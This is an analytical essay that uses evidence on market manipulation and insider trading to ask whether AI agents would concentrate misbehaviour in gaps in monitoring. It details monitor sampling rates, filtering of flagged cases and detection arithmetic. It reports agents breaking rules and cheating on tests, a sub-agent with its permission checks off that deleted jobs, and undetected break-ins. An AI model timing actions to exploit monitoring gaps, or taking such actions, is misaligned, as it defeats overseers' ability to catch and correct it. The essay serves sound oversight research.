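# Misconduct in periods of thin oversight: evidence from financial markets and its use in reviewing AI agents

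## What thin oversight is and what would count as concentration

Oversight means checking what people or machines do against a set of rules. It seldom covers everything. Regulators have too few investigators to examine every trade, inspectors visit a given restaurant or nursing home only a few days a year, and companies that run AI agents review only part of what the agents do. (An AI agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, running commands, editing files and calling other programs.) Oversight is thin when the checking falls well below its usual level, as it may at night, during a staff shortage or after a budget cut.

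Economists have long asked whether offenders choose times when oversight is thin. Financial markets are unusually well suited to studying this, because exchanges record every order and the strength of surveillance varies between hours, countries and years. Developers of AI agents now face the same question when they decide how to review their agents' actions. Reviewers who leave a gap miss a proportionate share of harmful actions if those actions fall at random, but they can miss nearly all of them if the agent holds them back for the gap.

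### From an alert to a prosecution

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) handles the day-to-day policing of stockbrokers. It is a private non-profit body that answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms carry out the first layer of surveillance themselves. According to FINRA's *Manipulative Trading*, they must have a process for identifying suspicious trades and must promptly investigate each one internally. The same guidance notes that some firms set alert thresholds too high or too low to identify anything meaningful, while some leave alerts unread for too long or assign too few staff to the work. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a firm whose system produced more than 15 million alerts, nearly all of which staff closed without meaningful review.

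FINRA runs a second layer of oversight across the whole market. In the speech *Equity Market Surveillance Today and the Path Ahead*, FINRA's chief executive described more than 175 computer programs that search the combined records of brokers and exchanges for known forms of abuse (Cook, 2017). One form is layering, in which a trader enters orders without intending to complete them, so that others see heavy demand and move the price. A match produces an alert, which an analyst studies. If the analyst still suspects abuse, FINRA may send an examination team to the broker and then bring an enforcement case, or refer the matter to the SEC if the suspect is outside FINRA's jurisdiction. For insider trading (trading on confidential information), the analysts start from unusual movements in price or volume. According to Markets Media, they combine these with a timeline of the trades and a map of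 the relationships between the people who profited. The SEC can bring a civil case and can refer the matter to the Department of Justice for a criminal one.

Each layer is much narrower than the one before. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) gives an average of 884.9 billion market events a day (orders, quotes, trades and the like), a little over 6,500 investigations and examinations for cause in the year, and 1,729 cases referred to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement. Software checks almost everything (Cook put its coverage at 99.5% of US stock trading volume), but people review very little. So when oversight of a market weakens, it most likely weakens among the analysts and investigators who follow up what the software finds.

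### Reviewing an AI agent's log

Reviewers work from a log of the agent's actions. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement inside the leading AI companies. Separate AI models, called monitors, read transcripts of the agents' work and flag whatever looks suspicious, and people then judge the flagged cases and decide what to do. The review is offline, meaning that it happens after the agent has acted. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's version covers both the agents' use of tools and their internal reasoning, once a session has ended. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a checkpoint after an irreversible action can only document the result.

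The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which described its internal monitoring in April 2026. One monitor reads only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning. It covers all output with extended reasoning from the most common agent set-ups, and 5% of output from elsewhere that has both extended reasoning and signs of tool use. A second monitor also reads the prompt, which contains the input the agent received. It samples 25% of calls in which agents from common set-ups take an action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and a further 0.02% of all traffic. At the end of the process, researchers read about 50 trajectories (complete records of an agent's run) a week.

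Those percentages understate the coverage of long sessions. A prompt usually includes the session's history, so one sampled call can show the monitor many earlier actions. Suppose a bad action is followed by nine more calls, and each of the ten calls has an independent chance of being sampled. At 25% a call, the chance that the monitor sees the action at least once is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. At 0.2% a call, it is about 2%, so coverage still differs widely between the two kinds of traffic.

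Monitoring an agent's activity also doesn't guarantee that misconduct will be caught. Anthropic found that its first monitor flagged 96% of one set of conversations chosen for stealth, but only 72% of a set of artificial single outputs that contained misaligned reasoning. Flagged cases then pass through a filter for false alarms. When the company planted five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic, four got through the filter. The monitor also flagged two real incidents in which a model inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but neither went any further. GovAI therefore wants companies to publish the share of planted attacks that reach a human reviewer, instead of the share that a monitor flags.

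### Four measures

Monitoring density is the share of actions in a period that a person or a program examines. Detection probability is the chance that reviewers find a given bad action. It is the product of two chances:

detection probability = chance of examination × chance that the examination recognises the action

The broker with 15 million alerts had a high monitoring density if we count only its software, but its detection probability must have been close to zero. An agent with only 0.2% of its calls sampled has the opposite problem, a low monitoring density. Even a perfect monitor would find a one-call offence only once in 500 times at that sampling rate. A monitor that recognises 90% of offences and samples 25% of calls would find it more than one time in five.

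A thin window is a period in which the detection probability is clearly lower than at other times. Either factor can create one. On 24 August 2015, a day of sudden heavy trading, FINRA received 75 billion records, twice its daily average at the time. Cook reported that its rented computing capacity expanded to process them all, so density did not fall. Analysts' working hours do not expand in the same way, so such a day could still be thin if it produced more alerts than they could read. A permanently neglected channel, such as traffic sampled at 0.2%, is a weak place rather than a window, though an offender could use it for the same purpose.

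The last measure is the concentration ratio, the share of actions that are bad in thin windows divided by the share at other times. If an agent performs 2,000 actions at weekends, 40 of them bad, and 8,000 on weekdays, 60 of them bad, the shares are 2% and 0.75%, and the ratio is about 2.7. A ratio of 1 means no concentration. The ratio uses shares because a quiet period has fewer actions of every kind, so raw counts would make misconduct there look less concentrated than it is.

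The effect of the concentration ratio depends on what share of an agent's actions fall in thin windows. If a tenth do and the ratio is 1, a tenth of the bad actions fall there too. At a ratio of 10, 53% do. Anthropic concedes that an AI sufficiently aware of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring, but thinks its current models are unlikely to exploit them competently. It treats the missing coverage as a roughly fixed reduction in the monitor's performance, which is reasonable if the ratio is near 1 but much too optimistic if it is well above 1.

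### Thin trading is not thin oversight

Traders also call a market thin when few people are buying and selling, and the two meanings are often confused. Such a market has low liquidity, meaning that little can change hands quickly without moving the price. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people currently offer to buy or sell. The sell offers below are for an invented share that last traded at $10.00, at a busy time and at a quiet one.

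| Asking price | Shares on offer, busy time | Shares on offer, quiet time |
|---|---|---|
| $10.01 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $10.05 | 2,000 | 200 |
| $10.20 | 5,000 | 700 |

Someone who buys 1,000 shares at the busy time takes the first line and leaves the price at $10.01. At the quiet time, the same order uses up all three lines and leaves the price at $10.20. Price impact is how far a trade of a given size moves the price, here one cent at the busy time and twenty cents at the quiet time. If the buyer also holds a contract that pays out on the last price of 50,000 shares, the order adds $500 to the contract's value at the busy time and $10,000 at the quiet time, for about $140 more spent on the shares.

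A manipulator would therefore prefer quiet periods even if regulators examined every order with equal care at all hours. Quiet periods also recur. FINRA notes that overnight trading in US shares remains limited in volume. But manipulation can also be profitable at busy times. Cook said the open and the close are generally the two busiest times of the trading day, and FINRA had just built a new program to look for artificial price rises at those times.

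### Three effects that produce the same pattern

A concentration ratio above 1 can arise in three ways. In a level effect, weaker oversight leads to more misconduct overall. In a timing effect, offenders commit the same amount of misconduct but move it to when oversight is weaker. In an opportunity effect, misconduct clusters where the gain is largest and would do so whatever the oversight. To illustrate all three with the agent that has busy weekends, suppose reviewers once covered the whole week evenly and then cut back at weekends, while the agent's workload stayed the same.

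| Effect | Bad actions before the cut (weekday / weekend) | Bad actions after the cut (weekday / weekend) | Ratio after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 1.0 |
| Level | 80 / 20 | 80 / 40 | 2.0 |
| Timing | 80 / 20 | 60 / 40 | 2.7 |
| Opportunity | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 2.7 |

The timing effect and the opportunity effect give identical figures after the cut, so only the earlier period can distinguish them. Under the opportunity effect, weekend misconduct was already high when reviewers watched the weekend closely. The weekday figures distinguish a level effect from a timing effect. New misconduct raises the total and leaves the weekday figures unchanged, whereas postponed misconduct lowers the weekday figures by as much as it raises the weekend figure.

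Unexpected gaps in oversight also help to distinguish these explanations. An offender can save an action for an announced gap, which should produce a dip in misconduct just beforehand, but cannot do so for a breakdown they did not foresee. The useful comparison for the opportunity effect is between situations with the same level of review but different potential gains, or the same potential gain but different levels of review. Real cases may mix all of these effects, and the question is then how much each contributes.

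The level effect can occur without any choice by the offender. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the damage, and believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. Weak review and weak controls occurred together, and that alone would produce more accidents in unwatched places.

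According to the same blog, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's raised risk rating all occurred in traffic that the company sampled at 0.2%. Agents could have misbehaved there because coverage was poor, but an opportunity effect would account for the incidents just as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that cybersecurity tests reward persistence in getting around obstacles, that testers run them many thousands of times, and that the models in these incidents had their usual safeguards off.

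Changes in market misconduct can also be hard to explain. In a pump-and-dump scheme, fraudsters acquire a cheap share, lure victims into buying it and sell to them as the price rises. FINRA had warned brokers about such schemes around small companies' initial public offerings (IPOs). It now sees fewer suspected cases at that point and more months later, but gives no cause. The warning may have led to displacement, meaning that fraudsters moved the offence to another time or place because of the oversight. Fraud may also be more profitable at the later date, since some of these companies privately sell large blocks of shares to selected foreign investors well after the IPO, and whoever controls most of the tradable shares can move the price more easily. The reason for a fall in alerts can be just as unclear. A year after FINRA began sending brokers reports on suspected layering, Cook said,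 its layering alerts had fallen by 82%. Brokers may have stopped the practice, or some traders may have found a version that the software did not detect.

Counts of caught offences cannot show whether misconduct is concentrated in periods of thin oversight, because fewer offences are caught when fewer people are looking. If reviewers catch 20% of 100 bad actions in a well-watched period and 0.2% of 1,000 in a thinly watched one, they catch 20 and 2, so the period with ten times the misconduct appears to have a tenth as much. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, Anthropic said that the earliest of its models' break-ins happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. The company began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, and a count of detected break-ins in June would have been zero. Market totals are also hard to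 interpret. In FINRA's *Key Statistics*, daily market events rise from 315.4 billion in 2020 to 716.0 billion in 2024 while market-abuse referrals fall from 1,781 to 1,369, which might mean cleaner trading or more thinly stretched investigators. Economists try to correct for uncaught offences by modelling offending and detection together. Reviewers of AI agents have a more direct remedy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends having people read a sample of the cases that no monitor flagged and weighting the results to match the real mix of traffic.

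## How an offender weighs gain against detection

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, offenders need no unusual motives, because they differ from other people in their costs and benefits. Becker studied how much a society should spend on enforcement, not when offenders act, but his formula extends easily to timing.

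In Becker's version, an offence brings an income Y even if a court later convicts the offender. Conviction has probability p and costs a penalty f, with prison terms converted into money. Someone who cares only about the average outcome therefore expects Y − pf. Offenders in financial markets often have to give up their profits as well, so it helps to separate the lost profit from the rest of the penalty. If G is the gain from an undetected offence, and F is what a detected offender loses on top of that gain, then

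expected value = (1 − p)G − pF

This is Becker's formula with Y = G and f = G + F. Here p is the probability of detection, assuming that punishment always follows detection. If regulators drop some cases, p must be lower than the probability of detection.

G and p can change from hour to hour. An offender with a single act to commit works out its value at each available time and picks the time when it is highest, or does nothing if the value is never positive.

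### One act, two possible times

Suppose a trader can push up a share price either at the market close or during a quiet night session. More contracts depend on the closing price, so the gain is 100 at the close and 40 at night. Reviewers also watch the close more carefully, so the probability of detection is 5% at the close and 1% at night.

| Penalty F | Value at the close | Value at night | Best choice |
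|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95 − 25 = 70 | 39.6 − 5 = 34.6 | Close |
| 1,500 | 95 − 75 = 20 | 39.6 − 15 = 24.6 | Night |
| 2,000 | 95 − 100 = −5 | 39.6 − 20 = 19.6 | Night |
| 4,000 | 95 − 200 = −105 | 39.6 − 40 = −0.4 | Neither |

With a penalty of 500, the trader acts at the close, even though it is better watched and detection is five times as likely. The extra four percentage points of risk add 20 in expected penalties, while acting at the close adds 55.4 in expected gain. The trader switches to the less-watched time once the penalty exceeds 1,385, because 4% of the penalty is then more than 55.4.

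Harsher punishment can therefore produce concentration where there was none. Every additional 100 of penalty costs the trader 5 at the close but only 1 at night, so the night becomes relatively more attractive until the penalty reaches 3,960 and deters both acts. (More review would deter both as well, at rates that a later section works out.)

The displacement here depends on the trader having only one act to commit. A trader who could act at both times would do so at penalties of 500 and 1,500. At 2,000, that trader would stop acting at the close but continue at night as before. The concentration ratio would rise without displacement, because the heavier penalty prevented one offence and did not affect the other.

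Becker also allowed for attitudes to risk. At a penalty of 1,385, the two times have the same expected value, but the close carries a greater chance of a heavy loss. A cautious offender would therefore prefer the night, while one who enjoys risk would keep choosing the close until the penalty was somewhat higher. Becker cites estimates for seven kinds of serious crime in the United States, which show that offending usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of the punishment. In his theory, this suggests that offenders enjoy risk.

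### When a gap attracts misconduct

Thin oversight attracts misconduct only if oversight varies, the offender knows or can learn how it varies, the offender can delay the act, and later review is unlikely to catch it.

The detection probability itself has to vary, and staffing levels may not reflect it. At the broker with 15 million barely reviewed alerts, an offender would have gained very little by waiting for a holiday.

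The offender acts on a belief about p, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose the trader in the example faces a penalty of 2,000 and knows only that the detection probability averages 3%. Offending at the close then seems to be worth 97 − 60 = 37, and offending at night 38.8 − 60 = −21.2. Because the trader doesn't know the schedule, they choose the close, where the true value is −5 and reviewers are most likely to find the offence. Offenders can learn, though, from published rules, from what happens to others, or by testing the system with minor breaches.

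An offender who waits may lose the opportunity. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2019), in *Becker Meets Kyle*, include this risk in a two-period model of insider trading, where the insider's news may become public before the second period. In the example with a penalty of 1,500, acting at night is worth 24.6 and acting at the close is worth 20. If there is a 20% chance that the opportunity will be gone by nightfall, waiting is worth only 0.8 × 24.6 = 19.7, so acting at the close is better. The time available also limits which gaps in oversight an offender can use. In the cases Kacperczyk and Pagnotta collected, the median time between receiving a tip and its publication was 13 days, which is long enough to wait for a busy afternoon but seldom for next year's budget cut.

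Exchanges and AI companies keep records, so later review can catch offences that reviewers missed at first. Suppose an audit some months afterwards finds one in ten of these, regardless of the hour they were committed. The overall detection probability rises to 14.5% at the close and 10.9% at night. With a penalty of 2,000, even this weak audit is enough to make neither act worth committing. The audit does not help if the records are missing or if the offender does not care what happens months later.

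### Offenders who do not calculate

Becker assumed that a higher probability of conviction or a heavier penalty leads to fewer offences, though he did not assume that offenders have perfect knowledge or calculate very fast. AI models do not reliably respond this way. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested this by giving twelve models the job of a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required purchases above $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. Some versions of the instructions described the enforcement, which ranged from an "unlikely" audit with a fine of $2,400 to a "likely" audit with a fine of $7,200. An agent that followed Becker's formula would break the rule in the mildest case, where the expected fine is a fraction of the saving,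 and obey it in the harshest.

Gemini 3 Flash partly fitted this prediction. When the instructions worded the rule as a command, it complied in 34% of runs with the small fine and in 100% with the large one. But it also complied in every run that mentioned no fine, and a purely calculating offender would have no reason to obey a rule without a penalty. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. With the command wording, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied in every run, both without a fine and with the small one. Each percentage comes from at most 25 runs, so small differences mean little.

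The prospect of an audit also had uneven effects. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), a note promising human review of every file change clearly reduced cheating in only two of the five models that cheated. Neither experiment let a model choose when to act, but both bear on whether models weigh gain against detection at all. The timing model assumes that they do, which is evidently truer of some models than others.

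### Liquidity as leverage and as cover

The gain G also depends on liquidity, but whether liquidity raises or lowers it depends on the offence. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) provides the standard model for showing this, with three kinds of trader. An insider knows what a share will turn out to be worth, v, while everyone else knows only its average value, p₀. Noise traders buy and sell at random, for reasons unrelated to v. Market makers set the price and take the other side of every trade, but they see only the total of all orders, so they cannot tell the insider's part from the rest. A large total of buy orders may reflect good news or chance, so market makers raise the price according to the odds that the news is good.

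In the simplest version, with one round of trading and normally distributed quantities, Kyle finds a single equilibrium in which both the price and the insider's order follow straight-line rules:

price = p₀ + λ × (insider's order + noise orders)

insider's order = (v − p₀) / 2λ

λ = (standard deviation of v) / (2 × standard deviation of noise orders)

λ is the price impact of one share. More noise trading makes λ smaller, because any given order is then more likely to be noise. Kyle describes the noise traders as camouflage. The insider's own buying pushes the price up, so an order of x shares earns an average profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. The order above maximises this profit, at (v − p₀)² / 4λ. If noise trading doubles, λ halves, and the insider can trade twice as many shares with the same effect on the price and make twice the profit.

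A manipulator can face the same pricing rule without knowing anything about v. Suppose the manipulator holds a contract that pays out on the price of H shares, and buys x shares to raise that price. The contract gains λxH on average, but the manipulator overpays by λx per share, losing λx² in total. Profit is highest when x = H/2, where it equals λH²/4. The manipulator's profit is therefore proportional to price impact, λ, while the insider's is inversely proportional to it.

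The figures below are based on a standard deviation of $2 for the share's value, an insider who knows the share is worth $3 more than its average value, and a manipulator whose contract covers 4,000 shares.

| | Quiet market | Busy market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of noise orders | 1,000 shares | 2,000 shares |
| Price impact of 1,000 shares | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Insider's order | 1,500 shares | 3,000 shares |
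| Insider's expected profit | $2,250 | $4,500 |
| Manipulator's order | 2,000 shares | 2,000 shares |
| Manipulator's expected profit | $4,000 | $2,000 |

Low liquidity helps a manipulator because a small purchase then moves a price on which a much larger sum depends, whereas an insider benefits from high liquidity because it helps hide their trades.

The manipulator's column rests on the simplifying assumption that market makers do not expect manipulation. Kumar and Seppi (1990) analysed a full equilibrium in which traders hold futures contracts (agreements whose payout depends on a later price) and then trade in the underlying market to shift that price. They found that a trader with no private information still profits on average, but the profit falls towards zero as the number of manipulators grows.

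Leverage also depends on the size of the contract. In the formula above, doubling H quadruples the profit. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2021) gives the example of natural gas at the Houston Ship Channel. The benchmark price there is based on trades of about 1.4 million units of gas a week, while the futures contracts that pay out on it cover more than 75 million units for many delivery months. A trader with a large enough futures position can afford to overpay for physical gas because the loss may be small compared with the gain on the futures.

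Kyle kept the level of noise trading constant. Collin-Dufresne and Fos (2016), in *Insider Trading, Stochastic Liquidity, and Equilibrium Prices*, let it vary over time and found that insiders trade more aggressively when noise trading is high. If noise trading tends to return to its usual level, an insider can profit by waiting for a period when it is high.

Kyle's camouflage hides the insider from market makers, who would otherwise move the price, but not necessarily from a regulator, who can obtain individual account records. Strictly speaking, camouflage raises G without changing p. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta also treat the chance of detection as independent of trading volume, though they concede that this is a simplification. In practice, a busy market may also lower p, because an insider's order is less likely to cause the unusual movements that FINRA's analysts look for. Oversight during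 a busy hour could therefore be thin for insider trading but strong for manipulation, even with the same number of reviewers.

### Predictions for the evidence

If offenders weigh gain against detection in this way, several things should show up in the data:

- Where penalties are small beside the gains, misconduct should follow the gain and largely ignore gaps in oversight. Heavier penalties should push the concentration ratio up, until they deter offences in thin windows as well.
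- Offences in thin windows should be smaller on average. At a penalty of 2,000, an act at the close is worth committing only if it gains more than about 105, whereas at night anything above about 20 will do. Prosecuted insiders show a related pattern, acting on more valuable tips when legal risk rises.
- Concentration should be strongest around gaps that offenders can foresee, and among offences that can wait. A trader whose contract pays out on a particular day's price has to push the price that day or not at all.
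- Gaps in live checking should attract less misconduct if complete records survive and somebody reviews them later.
- Manipulators should favour markets with low liquidity, particularly where large contracts depend on the price. Comerton-Forde and Putnins (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, do find manipulated closing prices most often in shares with middling to low liquidity.
- Insiders should favour busy markets.

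The two predictions about liquidity describe effects of opportunity, so a researcher who finds more manipulation at night has to compare nights of similar liquidity before attributing any of it to thin oversight. For insider trading the bias is the opposite, because quiet periods give insiders poor cover. A rise in insider trading when a market is both quiet and poorly watched would therefore be harder to explain by opportunity alone.

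## Manipulating closing prices and expiry-day prices

A manipulator benefits from low liquidity, and also from knowing when a price will be used in other calculations. A share can trade at thousands of prices in a day, but many of these calculations use only the last one. Investment funds value their holdings at the closing price and charge fees on the total. Companies use closing prices to fix the terms of takeovers, and many futures and options pay out according to the price on the day they expire. Anyone with a large stake in one of these calculations has a reason to try to move the price in the final minutes of trading, and knows months ahead which days matter most.

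Raising the closing price is also cheap, because the manipulator has to hold the price up only until trading stops. Holding it up all afternoon would require buying from everyone who thought it too high, but those sellers have little time to respond at the close. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš note in *Pricing accuracy, liquidity and trader behavior with closing price manipulation* that the distortion typically reverses the next morning, by which time the contract has paid out.

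Fund managers at RT Capital, a Canadian investment firm, manipulated closing prices 53 times in 1998 and 1999, adding more than $38 million to the portfolio's reported value. On the last trading day of February 1999, the firm overpaid by about $1,200 for shares in one company, which raised the stated value of its holding by $3.2 million. The firm earned only a percentage of that value in fees. At an assumed fee of 1% a year, charged monthly, the extra $3.2 million would bring in about $2,700, more than twice the $1,200 overpayment. Higher reported values also raised the managers' pay.

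Prosecutions reveal only the managers who were caught. Carhart, Kaniel, Musto and Reed (2002), in *Leaning for the Tape*, found the same behaviour across American share funds. Managers inflated their portfolios at the ends of quarters by buying more of the shares they already held, and trading and prices surged in the last minutes of the quarter. The inflation ranged from 0.5% a year for funds that held large companies to well over 2% for funds that held small ones, whose shares are easier to move. It was also greatest where managers had the most to gain, because investors put much more money into the funds with the best recent results.

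This looks like an opportunity effect. The gain jumps at the end of a quarter, and there is no obvious reason for oversight to weaken then. If anything, the close is one of the better-watched parts of the day, as FINRA's special program for it suggests. (How common the practice is remains uncertain, and a later section turns to estimates that allow for uncaught cases.)

### A laboratory market with a penalty

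Researchers can seldom observe in real markets what a manipulator would have done without a regulator. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš therefore built a small laboratory market with 96 business-school students as traders. Each student took part in one session of 16 trading periods, each 200 seconds long. In groups of twelve, they traded a share that would turn out to be worth 20, 40 or 80 units of experimental money. Every student started each period with four shares, 200 units of cash and a clue that ruled out one of the two wrong values. Half the students received each clue, so the group together had enough information to work out the right value.

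Two sessions had no manipulator. In another four, the experimenters secretly gave one student a different goal in half of the periods. This student's pay did not depend on the share's value at all:

manipulator's pay = 15 × (closing price − median price) + 250

If the last trade was 10 units above the period's median price, the manipulator earned an extra 150 units. The other students knew that a manipulator might be present, but not in which periods or who it was. After each period they guessed whether there had been one, winning 50 units if they were right and losing 50 if they were wrong.

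The last two sessions added a penalty. In each period, one student could choose to manipulate or to sit out and collect 250. If at least eight of the other eleven guessed that the manipulator had traded, the manipulator lost the amount they would otherwise have gained. Manipulation that would have gained 150 therefore left them with 400 if undetected and 100 if detected. In the earlier formula, this means F equals G, so the expected value is (1 − 2p)G and manipulation is profitable on average whenever the detection probability p is below 50%.

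Without a penalty, manipulators tended to sell shares around the middle of the period to raise cash and then bought heavily in the last ten seconds. They averaged 1.65 aggressive purchases per period, meaning purchases that filled orders at more than one price in the order book, compared with 0.14 for ordinary traders. Their presence left prices an average of 4.8 units further from the share's true value, and 10.3 units further in the final ten seconds, although the extra distortion at the end was not statistically significant by itself.

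With the penalty, 22% of potential manipulators declined to trade. Those who did trade bought most heavily in the second-to-last ten-second interval instead of the last, made less than a quarter as many purchases, and used less aggressive orders. Prices were no longer significantly less accurate than in the sessions with no manipulators.

### Deterrence and displacement in the experiment

Most of the change was deterrence, although the earlier peak suggests that manipulators also moved some purchases away from the moment when everyone expected them. If they had only bought ten seconds earlier, the new peak would have been about as high as the old one, but it was more than three-quarters lower. That fall excludes the effect of the 22% who chose not to trade, because the timing figures cover only periods in which the manipulator traded. For every 100 purchases at the peak without a penalty,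 there were fewer than 25 per active manipulator with one, and fewer than 20 if those who declined are counted as zero.

The remaining purchases may also have shifted earlier, but this is less certain. Different students took part in the two versions, each version had only 32 periods, and the paper reports no statistical test of the shift. The students who chose to trade despite the penalty may also have been those who would have bought earlier anyway. If the shift was real, it worked against the manipulator, because buying earlier gave other traders more time to sell and bring the price back down.

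The penalty had this effect even though detection was poor. Without it, students suspected a manipulator in 49% of guesses when there was one and in 43% when there was not. With it, the figures were 65% and 58%. Students were more suspicious under the penalty but hardly any better at telling whether a manipulator was present, since the gap stayed at about six percentage points. Manipulators could not see these figures, and about a quarter of those who traded under the penalty guessed afterwards that at least eight people had suspected them, enough to trigger it. Trading still earned more than sitting out, at 296 units on average against 250, so those who declined were probably cautious or overestimated the risk.

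The 22% figure should not be applied to real markets, because Comerton-Forde and Putniņš chose the size of the payoff and the threshold of eight guesses so that some students would manipulate and others would not, and they checked this in pilot sessions. The stakes were also small, with students taking home between $15 and $45 depending on their rank. The experiment is better evidence that a credible penalty can make manipulation smaller, and change how and when people do it, even when watchers are only slightly better than chance at spotting it.

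### SEBI's case against Jane Street

The largest recent case involves expiry days in India. On 3 July 2025, the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued an interim order accusing Jane Street, an American firm that trades with its own money, of manipulating share indices on 21 days. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reproduces the order. SEBI had not completed its investigation when it issued the order, and Jane Street denies the allegations. No court or tribunal has ruled on them.

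Most of the case concerns Bank Nifty, an index of twelve Indian bank shares. Traders can buy options on the index, which then expired every week. A call option pays out if the index finishes above an agreed level, and a put option if it finishes below. Options cost little compared with the shares they track, so they attract far more money and people. On 17 January 2024, an expiry day, about 1.6 million people and firms traded Bank Nifty options, while fewer than 27,000 traded futures on the index. SEBI put the day's options trading at 353 times the trading in the underlying shares, after converting each option into the value of shares that would gain or lose as much from a small move in the index. The positions below use the same conversion.

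SEBI alleges that Jane Street carried out a two-part scheme that day:

| | Morning (9:15 to 11:47) | Afternoon (11:49 to 15:30) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank shares and futures | Bought ₹43.7 billion | Sold ₹53.7 billion |
| Alleged effect on the index | Held it up | Pushed it down |
| Index options | Bought puts and sold calls, a bet of ₹321 billion on a fall | Closed some of the bet and let the rest expire |

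According to SEBI, the morning purchases made puts artificially cheap and calls artificially expensive, so Jane Street could place its bet at good prices. The afternoon sales then helped the bet pay off. The firm lost ₹616 million on the shares and futures and made ₹7.35 billion on the options. SEBI found the same pattern on 14 other days.

SEBI calls a second alleged method "extended marking the close". On 10 July 2024, Jane Street sold ₹28 billion of bank shares and futures in the last hour of trading. By the close it held options equivalent to a ₹442 billion bet on a fall in the Bank Nifty index. If the sales lowered the final index by 0.1%, the options would gain roughly ₹440 million, while selling everything at a 0.1% worse price would cost the firm only ₹28 million. SEBI identified the same method on two other days for Bank Nifty and on three days in May 2025 for the Nifty 50, a broader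 index.

These figures are stronger evidence of a motive than of an effect on prices. SEBI measured the effect by comparing the price of each Jane Street trade with that of the trade just before it and adding up the differences. By this measure, Jane Street's morning purchases of ICICI Bank shares on 17 January had a combined effect of +₹1,653 a share, and everyone else's trades had an effect of −₹1,659. Yet the share traded at only about ₹990 and fell by ₹6.45 over the period. The two totals almost cancel because they have to add up to the actual change in price. A buyer who repeatedly accepts the sellers' price will build up a large positive total even if the price slips back after every purchase. The calculation is good evidence that Jane Street bought aggressively, but it does not show where the index would have been without the firm's trades.

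The choice of days also limits what we can learn from the case about timing. SEBI started with Jane Street's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, kept the 19 that were expiry days, and examined most of those in detail. Because SEBI left out the other days, we cannot tell from this sample whether suspicious trading was concentrated on expiry days. Jane Street's profits were concentrated on them, since weekly options expire on only about one trading day in five. But an honest options trader might also make most of their money on the days when options trading is heaviest.

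### Jane Street's defence and the appeal

Jane Street describes its trading as index arbitrage, profiting from a gap between the price of an index and the prices of the shares in it. If demand has made index options too expensive relative to bank shares, an arbitrageur sells the index through options and buys the shares. The two positions offset each other, so the trader profits when the gap closes, whichever way the market goes. An honest arbitrageur will also trade heavily on expiry day. When the options expire, the arbitrageur no longer needs the shares, and the safest time to sell them is during the period that sets the options' final value. Both arbitrage and manipulation would therefore produce heavy trading near the close.

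On the morning of 17 January, Jane Street bought shares and sold the index, which fits this account. The sizes of the trades are harder to explain, because the bet on a fall was 7.3 times as large as the share purchases, which could have offset only about a seventh of it. Jane Street told SEBI in 2024 that such trades served to manage its overall exposure to the index. Yet it began selling the shares shortly before noon, while its bet in the expiring options kept growing until almost two o'clock. Both changes increased the amount it would lose if the index rose.

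Other evidence favours the firm. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026), Jane Street's lawyer argued that the bank shares rose or fell regardless of its trading, and that they rose when it was selling. SEBI's figures for 10 July show that Jane Street sold futures on eleven banks in the last hour, and that for eight of them the price was slightly higher at its last sale than at its first. Index futures also rose slightly. Prices might have risen further without the sales, but to show that, SEBI would need to estimate what the market would otherwise have done.

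The firm also told the tribunal that the stock exchange and SEBI's own surveillance department had both examined its trading earlier and found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Their reports, from November and December 2024, covered January 2023 to April 2024. That period includes 12 of the 18 Bank Nifty days in SEBI's order, among them 17 January, but not the other six or the three days in May 2025. If Jane Street's description of the reports is right, two sets of specialists examined much of the same trading as the later team and reached a different conclusion.

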